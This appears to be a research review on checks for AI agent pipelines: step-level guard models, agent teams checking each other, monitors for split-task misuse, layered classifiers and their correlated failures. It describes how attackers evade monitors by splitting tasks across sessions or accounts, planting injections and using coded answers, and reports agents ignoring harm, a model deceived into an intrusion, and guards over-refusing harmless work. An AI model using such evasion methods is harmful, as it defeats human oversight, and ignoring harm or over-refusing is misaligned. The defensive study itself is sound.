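Checks inside the pipeline need a model that can judge a single action before it happens, but many guard models learned to judge complete records of finished runs. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skill at judging whole runs carries over to single actions. It compared several guards on three benchmarks of whole runs and two of single steps. The table gives average accuracy.

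| Model | Whole runs | Single steps |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 76.4% | 60.8% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, with no guard training | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4, with no guard training | 83.0% | 81.3% |

The two columns come from different tests, so the rankings within each column are more informative than the differences between columns. AgentDoG beats TS-Guard on whole runs but trails it by more than 30 points on single steps. AgentDoG was trained from a version of Qwen3-4B, so the training apparently improved its judgement of whole runs but worsened its judgement of single steps. On one of the single-step tests, AgentDoG's accuracy was 53.7%, while a content filter that caught none of the unsafe actions scored 71.1% because most of the actions were safe.

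AgentDoG raises many false alarms. In a further analysis by Zheng and colleagues, it flagged 98.8% of unsafe cases but cleared only 26.5% of safe ones. In the MAS-Guard tests, Kachuee and colleagues used AgentDoG to check tool calls and replies, and the share of harmless tasks that GPT-5.6-Terra completed fell from 50.0% to 25.5%. In one case, a user asked for the name of the Zodiac killer. AgentDoG classified the web search as unsafe and blocked it, and the agent gave no answer.

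One likely reason is that suspicious text in a record is better evidence about a whole run than about the next step. Suppose the database agent has just read the planted row. It might next query the full staff records, which is unsafe, or report the averages, which is fine. Both actions follow the same alarming text, so a guard that has learned to associate such text with unsafe runs may block either one.

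StepGuard's training data comes from an automatic process that creates runs in which an agent makes an unsafe decision at a known step. For each run, the process keeps everything before that step and generates two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it notices the danger and finishes the task another way. It also creates harmless runs with the same tools, so that StepGuard can't treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. Training gives extra weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, StepGuard currently judges less accurately.

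Zheng and colleagues then used the guards to check a working agent's tool calls. On AgentDojo, StepGuard cut attack success from 25.1% to 1.2% with no loss of completed work. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more changeable tasks, it cut attack success from 21.2% to 9.3%, but completed work fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. On AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful, the harm score fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. These tests involved a single agent and no attacker who adapted to the guard, so they are weak evidence about the messages between agents, where MAS-Guard's local checks performed poorly.

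A guard trained on whole runs still fits naturally at the end of a run. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) proposes a single review of the entire record just before the final reply, partly because checking every call would slow down long tasks. In the salary request, this review would happen after the email had been sent.

### Can the agents check each other?

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in a team were often worse at noticing when something was wrong than the same model working alone. Without this finding, it would seem reasonable to skip the work of installing separate guards and rely on the agents, since they can already read each other's output.

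Their experiments had no attacker. They gave a task either to one agent or to a team with a project manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model, and repeated this with five models. The manager split the work into eight parts and could read files and run programs. On the team, only the coders could edit files, and they couldn't message each other.

In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average to $1,445 even if everyone else was discharged.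 Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to know which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a team on one task is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on another.

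Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had another model read every agent's record and note whether anyone ran the finished program on real data, saw that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Agents that saw the harm sometimes said that fixing it was someone else's job, argued that it didn't need fixing, or ignored it. Each coder had a part to finish, and following instructions well usually means staying within that part.

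Srinivasan and colleagues tried three kinds of review to close the gap: coders reviewing each other's work, a dedicated reviewer for each coder, and the manager reviewing everything. They tested each with and without instructions for reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, and none of the six versions closed the gap. A group chat helped with some models. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap either, as expected under diffusion of responsibility.

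Two other measures did better. In the first, the manager named one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. In the second, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and gave it to everyone. The table shows the estimated gain in safety score over the plain team, in percentage points, across the five models.

| Set-up | Sepsis | News articles |
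|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Only the combination of the safety lead and the specification was reliable, though the paper's abstract credits both measures. On average, the safety lead brought sepsis teams up to the level of a single agent, but it made almost no difference on the news task. The specification helped modestly on both tasks, and its effect varied between models. Even the combination closed only about two thirds of the gap on the news task.

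The safety lead and the specification seem to work differently. In the sepsis task, testing, noticing and fixing accounted statistically for 76% of the safety lead's gain but only 6% of the specification's. The specification apparently made each coder more cautious within their own part without leading anyone to test the whole. The same three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but only 16% in the news task, where the result was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis gap well but the news gap only partly, at best. Even in the sepsis task the evidence is correlational, because the experiment randomly assigned the set-ups but not the behaviours.

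In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals for clients whose requests ranged from waste management to evading sanctions. The results with Opus 4.1 were similar. An ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the team's ethics score above that of a single agent, and adding a specification raised it further. For most of the other models, the gap between the team and a single agent was smaller to begin with. All the models were from Anthropic. All the tests used a single agent's choice as the standard, although a person might reasonably strike a different balance between cost and safety.

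In the salary pipeline, the mail agent might notice an odd second recipient and assume the orchestrator had already checked it. These results suggest explicitly assigning one agent to compare the outgoing email with the user's request and giving it the authority to block the email. That helps with ordinary carelessness, but an attacker could target that agent. ACIArena's results for CAMEL showed how much damage a compromised critic can do, and the safety lead in these experiments could edit every file.

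## What can be seen only by a check that views the whole task?

A check that views the whole task can detect harm that no single call contains. Some forbidden results can be assembled from parts that are each allowed, and a check that reads one part at a time is right to pass them all. This is the strongest argument for central checking, because better local checks can't solve the problem.

Suppose company policy lets managers query a salary database for average pay by department but not for what any one person earns. In May a manager asks for the planning department's headcount and average salary, and the database returns eight people at $60,000. In June, after one person has joined, the same request returns nine people at $62,000. If nobody else's pay changed, the newcomer earns 9 × 62,000 − 8 × 60,000, or $78,000. Viewed alone, each query is ordinary, and blocking it would be a false alarm.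 Only a check with access to both can work out that the second answer reveals a salary.

### Safe parts, harmful whole

The parts can even come from different models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tried to get models to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw, across 300 combinations of task and flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the test, never produced one. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, complied with the requests but succeeded only 2% of the time in a single attempt and 3.3% of the time when it split the task into steps. The two models together succeeded 43% of the time. Opus did only harmless work, so a check on its traffic would have had nothing to block. GPT-4, not a security expert, graded the programs, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

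Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, derived a limit on what any local check can achieve. They consider an attack that passes through a pipeline in fragments, and a check that reads one fragment at a time. For each fragment,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ *d*

where *d* is the total variation distance between attack fragments and harmless text, as the check receives them. This distance is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. If *d* is 0.05 and the check blocks 1% of harmless fragments, it can catch at most 6% of the attacker's. A more capable classifier doesn't raise the limit, because *d* depends on the text it receives.

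Splitting an attack doesn't by itself bring *d* close to zero. On AgentDojo, a trained injection detector still distinguished crudely split attacks from ordinary tool results with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84. (AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random harmful case a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one.) When the fragments resembled normal tool results, the AUC fell to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

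Joining the fragments into one long text left the score at about 0.50, so a gateway that collects everything and runs the same classifier over it may gain nothing. The score rose to 1.00 only with a monitor that tested whether the pieces could be grouped and ordered into a single object. That perfect score is weak evidence about other attacks, since the main experiments used three fragments and one family of hidden programs.

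### Monitors that read a sequence of requests

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much a monitor gains from seeing a user's history. They wrote questions, mostly on biology, that well-guarded models refuse, and split them into innocent-looking parts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of the original questions but 42% of the parts. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model from Meta, had to distinguish these parts from parts of questions that well-guarded models do answer. Reading one prompt at a time, it had an AUC of 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on examples of the attack.

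Brown and colleagues' history-based monitor keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and gives them to a judging model with every new request. This raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama-Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama-3-70B, so a model must be fairly capable to use the extra context. The monitor needs a small store per user and one more model call per request. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent ones, which an attacker can push out with harmless questions. But enough harmless padding still sharply raised false alarms for every monitor they tried.

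A wide view can change both what a monitor reads and what it judges, and a newer benchmark separates the two. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, along with harmless counterparts and a set of prompt injections. The table gives results for Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. The "caught" column reports detection with false alarms allowed on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, a generous limit. A first flag is well timed if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal.

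| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split tasks: AUC | Split tasks: caught | Split tasks: first flag well timed | Injections: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 |
| Conversation so far | The requests taken together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 |
| Conversation so far | The agent's action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
| Quotations picked from the conversation | Those quotations | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 |

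The first and third monitors judge the same thing, so the gain from 78% to 94% comes from reading more. The second monitor was slightly better on split tasks but no better than guessing on injections. All the injection transcripts contain the planted instruction and differ only in whether the agent obeyed it, so a monitor that rates how harmful the text sounds can't tell them apart. A builder who gives a monitor a wider view should therefore still have it judge what the agent does.

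The AUC of 0.904 for a monitor that reads only the current message is much higher than Hu and Wang's 0.50, probably because the parts in this benchmark are less well disguised. In many of the split tasks, the agent did something openly harmful several requests before the one that completed the goal. A wide view helps more when the attacker leaves less evidence in each part, so tests with poorly disguised parts will understate its benefit.

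Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues count these as failures, which is debatable, since an early flag still stops the attack. They worry that monitors often reacted to preparatory steps that did no direct harm and that honest users also take. One model wrote all the benchmark's conversations and simulated all the tool results. Good scores on the benchmark also don't show whether a monitor would catch an attacker who is trying to evade it.

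### One classifier for question and answer, or two?

The smallest whole task a check can view is one question with its answer. Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its models against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers got around the output classifier by having the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question together with the answer as the model writes it.

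Human testers then tried to break each system. An attack counted as high-risk if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table also includes two later systems that still read the question and answer together but send only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) |
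|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Reading both sides together roughly halved the rates of successful attacks and refusals, but used 50% more compute. The drop in successful attacks is weak evidence, because if the first two systems were equally strong, 226,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 of the 15 successes on average, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is stronger. Only one attack on it got answers to all eight questions, and that attack took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the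 four that did so against the older system.

The exchange classifier differs from the old output classifier in more than what it reads. It is a larger model, which accounts for the extra compute, and the two systems guarded different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the second difference mattered much. The classifier's larger size could explain part of the gain, though it wouldn't help much with an answer that makes sense only alongside its question. The later systems show that a classifier can read both together without using much compute.

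### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers have already used split tasks against a commercial service. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that misused Claude. The targets included government agencies, large technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers, and the attackers breached a small number of them, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

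*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attackers avoided notice by running their own orchestrator outside Anthropic's systems and having it give Claude Code small tasks that looked like defensive security work. The campaign targeted about thirty organisations. Anthropic later identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

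The attackers also deceived Claude in a way that didn't depend on splitting the task. Azarafrooz (2026) notes in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* that they convinced Claude it was doing authorised security testing, and that Claude carried out roughly 80% to 90% of the intrusion. The same story could have fooled a check with the full history. Still, the combined sessions exposed a campaign that the separate sessions had not, although some of the intrusions had already succeeded.

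### A central record is not a central gate

Anthropic found the campaign in its records rather than stopping it at a central gate that all traffic must pass. A central record is a shared store of past events. Checks in many places can add to it and consult it, while each still makes and enforces its own decisions. In the salary example, the database's check could look up which averages the manager already has and refuse the one that would reveal the newcomer's pay. The pipeline's other traffic would not have to pass through that check.

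Designers often treat the need to view the whole task as a reason to add a separate supervisor. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes dedicated monitoring agents because an ordinary agent sees only its own part of the conversation. A shared record that local checks consult would also provide the wider view, and could restore context that a subagent loses at a handoff.

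*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a record for each user. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which components they supplied. The system flags a user whose accumulated marks cover enough of the components for any one attack. Harmless sessions add no marks, so they can't push earlier evidence out.

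In tests on 336 scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0%. Both were rarely wrong when they raised an alarm. A simpler method, which gave a judging model the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions, caught 72.0%, so most of the gain came from keeping any history across sessions. Magnet can recognise only attacks that an expert has already broken down. The tests covered only two kinds of harm, and the attackers used one account and did not adapt.

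Brown and colleagues (2026) extend the record across accounts. They first built an attack in which a weak model divides hacking exercises among stronger agents, each with its own context. The weak model solved none alone but 37% to 40% with this help. At modest false-alarm rates, an ordinary monitor caught about 20% of these attacks but nearly every attack that split the task within one conversation.

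Their defence scores each request locally, then places it in a cluster with similar requests from other users. A judging model reviews the cluster only if the new request is suspicious or enough evidence has built up in the cluster. This adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests. The design is still partly a gate, because every request has to enter the record before it proceeds.

The new monitor had a moderate advantage over an ordinary one. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of campaigns, with false alarms on 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75%, with false alarms on 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, both with a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. In a stream with 27,200 harmless conversations, that rate means about 400 wrongful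 refusals. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor denied any one of its harmful requests, which might only delay the attacker.

### When nobody can link the parts

Both of these records depend on some sign that the parts belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines attackers who spread a task over accounts that the service can't connect. Even if a monitor could identify exactly what each request contributes to a forbidden task, it couldn't distinguish three accounts whose answers will be combined from those of three honest strangers who each need one answer.

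If attack requests and harmless ones look alike in every way the service can observe, and the attacker makes one attempt at each part, the lowest attack success rate a defender can guarantee is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

where *B* is the number of harmless requests the defender is willing to block, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task. In one case with 91 tasks made of 365 parts, and one harmless request for each part, *D* is 91. Stopping every attack would mean refusing a quarter of the harmless requests. The trade is much better when honest users return under stable, recognisable accounts. A defender could then stop all first attempts by refusing only 0.8% of harmless requests, but retries erode this advantage. At a similar refusal rate, attacks succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts per part and 92% of the time with sixteen.

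Sun and colleagues also tested ten defences, allowing false alarm rates of up to 1% on harmless requests that resembled the attacker's and 0.5% on everything else. On kinds of task the defences had not been trained on, every defence that stayed within these limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them on the second.

One of the ten was an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor, and it stopped none of the attacks. The different result is probably due mostly to the harmless traffic in each test. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among general coding and web tasks, while Sun and colleagues compared each part of an attack with harmless requests for the same function. Sun and colleagues also set stricter limits on false alarms than the rates the original monitor ran at. Real traffic probably falls somewhere between the two tests, but neither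 test measures where. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of split tasks for agents, still calls good defences an open research question.

Work split among providers is even harder to trace. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the model that did the harmful part was an open one that an attacker could run privately, so no company would have had a record of that part.

A company that builds its own pipeline can link the steps of a task more easily than a provider serving strangers can, because it runs the orchestrator. It can attach the same task number to every model call, tool call and message, and a local check can use that number to retrieve the task's history. That history will be incomplete if an outside vendor's agent does part of the work without returning a record of it, or if a user spreads requests over several accounts.

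### Long transcripts and private data

A complete history can be too long for a monitor to use well. Azarafrooz, who works for a security company, gave one model every incoming message from many sessions in order. Its detection rate fell by about half on a harder set of attacks that were visible only across sessions, although the text fitted easily within the model's capacity. A memory limited to the 50 most informative fragments did better on both sets. The test had only 54 scenarios per set and used models from one company. Pooling the sessions also meant that messages that were harmless in their own sessions could combine into an injection aimed at the monitor.

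*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found large differences between monitors when it lengthened transcripts from 2 turns to 64. Two of the seven monitors it tested were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict this drop. A builder therefore has to test a monitor at the length of a real task. Selecting evidence for the monitor first may also help, since in Pramod and colleagues' results the monitor that read selected quotations timed its flags best.

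A check that views the whole task also means more surveillance. Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as a surveillance mechanism over users, and they tested monitors on transcripts in which the agent refused a harmful request as soon as it arose. Most monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts, so in a real service a person might review a conversation in which no harm occurred. Linking accounts more firmly, through proof of identity or payment, would make split attacks easier to trace, but it would also reduce honest users' privacy and exclude some of them.

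The pooled log is also a target, because it gathers in one place the private data that agents pass to each other. With Magnet's method, the log could store less, keeping only marks on a list and not the conversations behind them. But a user who wanted to contest a false mark would then have no transcript to cite.

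## Do several checks multiply protection, or do they fail together?

Several checks usually stop more attacks than one, but fewer than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because checks tend to miss the same attacks. How much another check adds depends on how different it is from the existing ones and on whether the attack reaches it.

### The arithmetic

Suppose three checks read the planted row in the salary request, and each misses 10% of such rows. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one check makes a miss by another no more likely, a row gets past all three with probability

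0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

This calculation is the usual argument for defence in depth, the practice of layering safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a version in which several techniques lower the probability of failure from 0.01 to 0.0000000001 if they fail independently.

Now suppose that on a share *s* of attacks the three checks behave like copies of one another, so that they either all catch the attack or all miss it. If each check still misses a share *m* of attacks, the share that gets past all three is

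*s*·*m* + (1 − *s*)·*m*³

With *m* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.3, this is about 3.1%, roughly thirty times the rate for independent checks. The formula is a simple illustration with invented values, and real checks overlap to different degrees on different attacks, but it shows how quickly extra checks stop helping. With these values, one check misses 10%, two miss 3.7% and three miss 3.1%, and no number of further checks can bring the rate below 3%.

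Overlap between checks reduces false alarms. If any check can block, three checks that each independently flag 1% of harmless traffic will together stop about 3% of it, whereas three identical checks will stop only 1%. A check that differs from the others therefore adds more protection but also interrupts more legitimate work.

Multiplying miss rates also overstates protection when a check never reads the attack. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give an example with invented rates in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. An injection typed by the user gets past the model itself 40% of the time, an input classifier 30% and an output filter 50%, so 6% get past all three. An injection hidden in a retrieved document succeeds 80% of the time against the model alone and still succeeds 76% of the time with the input classifier added, because that classifier doesn't read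 retrieved text. The planted row is an attack of this second kind.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Engineers found shared failures in ordinary software long before language models existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson compared programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also describes a recent similar study by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve AI models solve 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

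Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and on a second leaderboard so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing two mediocre judging models with two excellent ones may therefore reduce their misses but make the remaining misses more alike.

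This evidence about safety checks is indirect, because Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong models gave the same wrong answer, and a check that can only allow or block has just one way to miss an attack. The protection from a stack of checks depends on how often they are wrong about the same case. Their third test comes closer to measuring this. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and for a typical pair of models from different companies, the departures from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation could come from quirks in the human ratings, which would make every model look wrong in the same direction.

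Different types of AI judges may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, at grading against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when instructed to avoid the literal reading that that model's maker had warned about. The study covered only two decision models and couldn't determine whether the shared errors came from similar training, ambiguous criteria or something else.

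Copying one classifier to every call is the extreme case of checks failing together. Two copies that read the same text normally return the same verdict, so the second adds nothing. Copies in different places extend coverage, because one can read the database row and another the database agent's report. But if the classifier misses an attack in the row because it is worded as a polite request in a comments field, it will probably miss the same request in the report, where the wording may be even more ordinary. When Hossain and colleagues tested one phrase-matching check in six places, all six copies together had almost no effect once the attacker reworded the attack.

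### Two judges, or a judge and a rule?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly tested whether checks on agents' actions miss the same cases. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. Four judging models and a rule layer of 174 text patterns each gave a separate verdict on every action. The table covers the rule layer and three of the judges, all Claude models. In the table, an action sent to a human reviewer counts as a catch.

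| Pair of checks | Dangerous actions both would miss if independent | Dangerous actions both missed |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 1.8% | 7.7% |
| Opus and Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Rules and Haiku | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Rules and Opus | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rules and Sonnet | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Multiplying the miss rates of individual checks predicts their combined miss rate well for a rule layer with a judge, but badly for two judges. Yang measures this with an effective number of independent checks. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions alone and 5.2% together, so the pair was equivalent to ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3 independent checks. A rule layer with one judge was equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1. Using a second judge from another company helped little, as pairing a DeepSeek model with each of the other judges gave 1.3 to 1.4.

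A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it would add to a stack. Yang gave the rule layer extra patterns for cloud services, which cut the layer's miss rate by about a fifth. But the expanded layer caught no more of the actions that a stack of three judges had let through, because the judges already caught nearly everything the new patterns did. A builder who wants to improve a stack should start with the attacks that every existing check missed.

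Sending doubtful actions to a human can also make a stack look stronger than it is. A fourth judge, listed in Yang's records as GPT-5.5, sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. It misses 1.4% of dangerous actions if reviewers stop all 47, and 9.8%, about the same as Haiku or Opus, if they stop none. The study included no human reviewers, and real ones may approve too readily, as Claude Code's users did, so 1.4% is a best case.

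These results have several limitations. Yang built the rule layer and patched it after seeing some of the test cases. The rule layer missed 52.9% of dangerous actions on tasks involving cloud services, which the original rules didn't cover. Even if two checks fail independently, one that misses half of all attacks will let through about half of what the other misses. On another team's collection of risky commands, every check missed most cases, and the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about midway between independence and complete overlap. Even on Yang's own data, the numbers were too small to establish independence. The tests also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knows the text patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

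### Does a stack perform as its parts predict?

Testing each check separately and then calculating their combined effect can make a stack look both safer and less disruptive than it is. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, old open model. These included a filter for unlikely text, two detectors that read the model's internal activity, a prompt that encourages refusal, and a separate guard model. The attacker was a user seeking answers to 100 harmful requests, with attacks optimised against each safeguard.

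Without protection, 74% of attacks succeeded. The guard model alone cut this to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. Four of the seven almost never changed the model's response to an optimised attack, so combining two of them would have added almost no protection, however correlated their failures were.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then removed the guard model and attacked the other six as a stack. All six had failed individually on 47% of requests, so the same share of attacks would be expected to succeed against the stack. But 57% succeeded, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone, so layering gave less than half the expected gain. They also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

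The assembled stack also refused more harmless requests than its seven safeguards did when tested separately. In the separate tests, 60% of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one safeguard, but the stack refused 83%. The extra 23 points were prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some safeguards rewrite the prompt or change how the model generates its answer, and together they can cause a refusal that none of them would cause alone. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals, the stack answered only two.

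Checks may miss the same requests for reasons other than similarity. Excluding the guard model, the correlation between two safeguards' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, where 1 means they failed on exactly the same requests. But two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. The safeguards failed together mainly because some harmful requests are easier than others to get answered, and accounting for each request's difficulty removed 71% of the association. Yang also found that difficulty explained part of the overlap between judges, but estimates of its share ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method. If difficulty is the main cause, replacing a weak safeguard with a different design of similar strength may change little.

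The results may not carry over to stronger models or safeguards. The full stack, with the guard model, let through only 2% of attacks, too few to test whether the stack did better or worse than predicted. The guard model's own result also depended on the attack method, since a second method got past it 19% of the time.

### When one check decides what the others read

Many layered designs save computation by sending only some traffic to the later checks. The rule that selects this traffic can determine how much those checks contribute, or whether they protect against an attack at all.

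*Deletion Is Not Substitution* measures the contribution of one stage in BARBICAN, a gateway built by the paper's own research group. Early layers handle the clear cases and send borderline prompts to an arbitrator, a small classifier meant to assess them more carefully. The gateway blocks any prompt the arbitrator classifies as harmful. It releases a prompt classified as harmless only if a separate release rule also passes it. Of 25,000 test prompts, half of them attacks, 7,453 went to the arbitrator, and almost 97% of those were attacks.

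Developers usually measure a stage's value by switching it off and counting the decisions that change. The arbitrator's measured value depended on what happened to the prompts it would have read.

| What happens to the arbitrator's prompts when it is off | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| They continue as if an earlier layer had allowed them | 674 |
| They stay unresolved, so the gateway blocks most of them | 135 |
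| The gateway treats them as attacks, which is its own fallback | 12 |

A better test leaves the stage in place but fixes its verdict, first to "harmful" for every prompt and then to "harmless". This showed that the arbitrator's verdicts could change at most 152 decisions, because the release rule blocked all its other prompts whatever the verdict. All 152 were attacks, so even a perfect arbitrator could do no better than one that called everything harmful. The 237 harmless prompts that reached this stage stayed blocked under either verdict.

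This is why replacing the arbitrator with a much stronger classifier changed only 16 decisions. The classifier correctly identified 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway released none of them. When the same classifier replaced an earlier stage, which helps decide where prompts go, it changed 1,015 decisions, caught slightly more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. BARBICAN's original arbitrator had a configuration fault that made it worse than guessing on the prompts it received, yet correcting the fault barely changed the gateway's overall accuracy. Counting that arbitrator as a layer of protection would have overstated how much protection the gateway provided.

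BARBICAN is only one system, but the problem may be common. The paper reviews 19 layered defences, 16 of which were tested by removing or isolating their components. No evaluation reported what share of the traffic reaching a later stage was harmful.

BARBICAN's routing mostly harmed legitimate prompts, because unresolved cases stayed blocked. A gate that lets cleared traffic skip the remaining checks is more dangerous. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes a defence whose first version had such a gate. A classifier scored each request for risk, and only flagged requests received extra protection, to spare harmless users the side effects. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, which then reached the model undefended and accounted for 73% of all successful attacks.

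The gate was a single point of failure in a design that appeared to have several layers. Even perfect protection behind it would have prevented only the other 27% of successful attacks. Cleared requests were also about four times as likely to succeed as flagged ones, though this may be partly because a request that seems harmless can get past both the classifier and the model.

Bayoumi and colleagues removed the gate, protected every request and added a check on the model's answer. Attack success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 26.3% to 9.7%. They also changed the type of protection, so removing the gate may not explain the whole drop. Protecting every request also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, from 9.6% with no defence to 19.6%.

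Claude Code's auto mode has the same kind of gate, since the second stage of its classifier can't catch an attack that the first stage missed. A builder can send a random sample of cleared traffic through the later checks, which would reveal what the gate misses with a small fraction of the computation needed to check everything. Routing by the tool an action uses is safer than routing by how suspicious the text looks, because an attacker can't change the tool's powers by rewording a message.

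### An attacker who can try again

A low joint miss rate protects less when an attacker can make many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of passing all three checks, the attacker needs about 693 attempts for a 50% chance of getting through at least once. At the 3.1% rate from the earlier example, about 22 attempts are enough. An attacker who learns from failures could need fewer.

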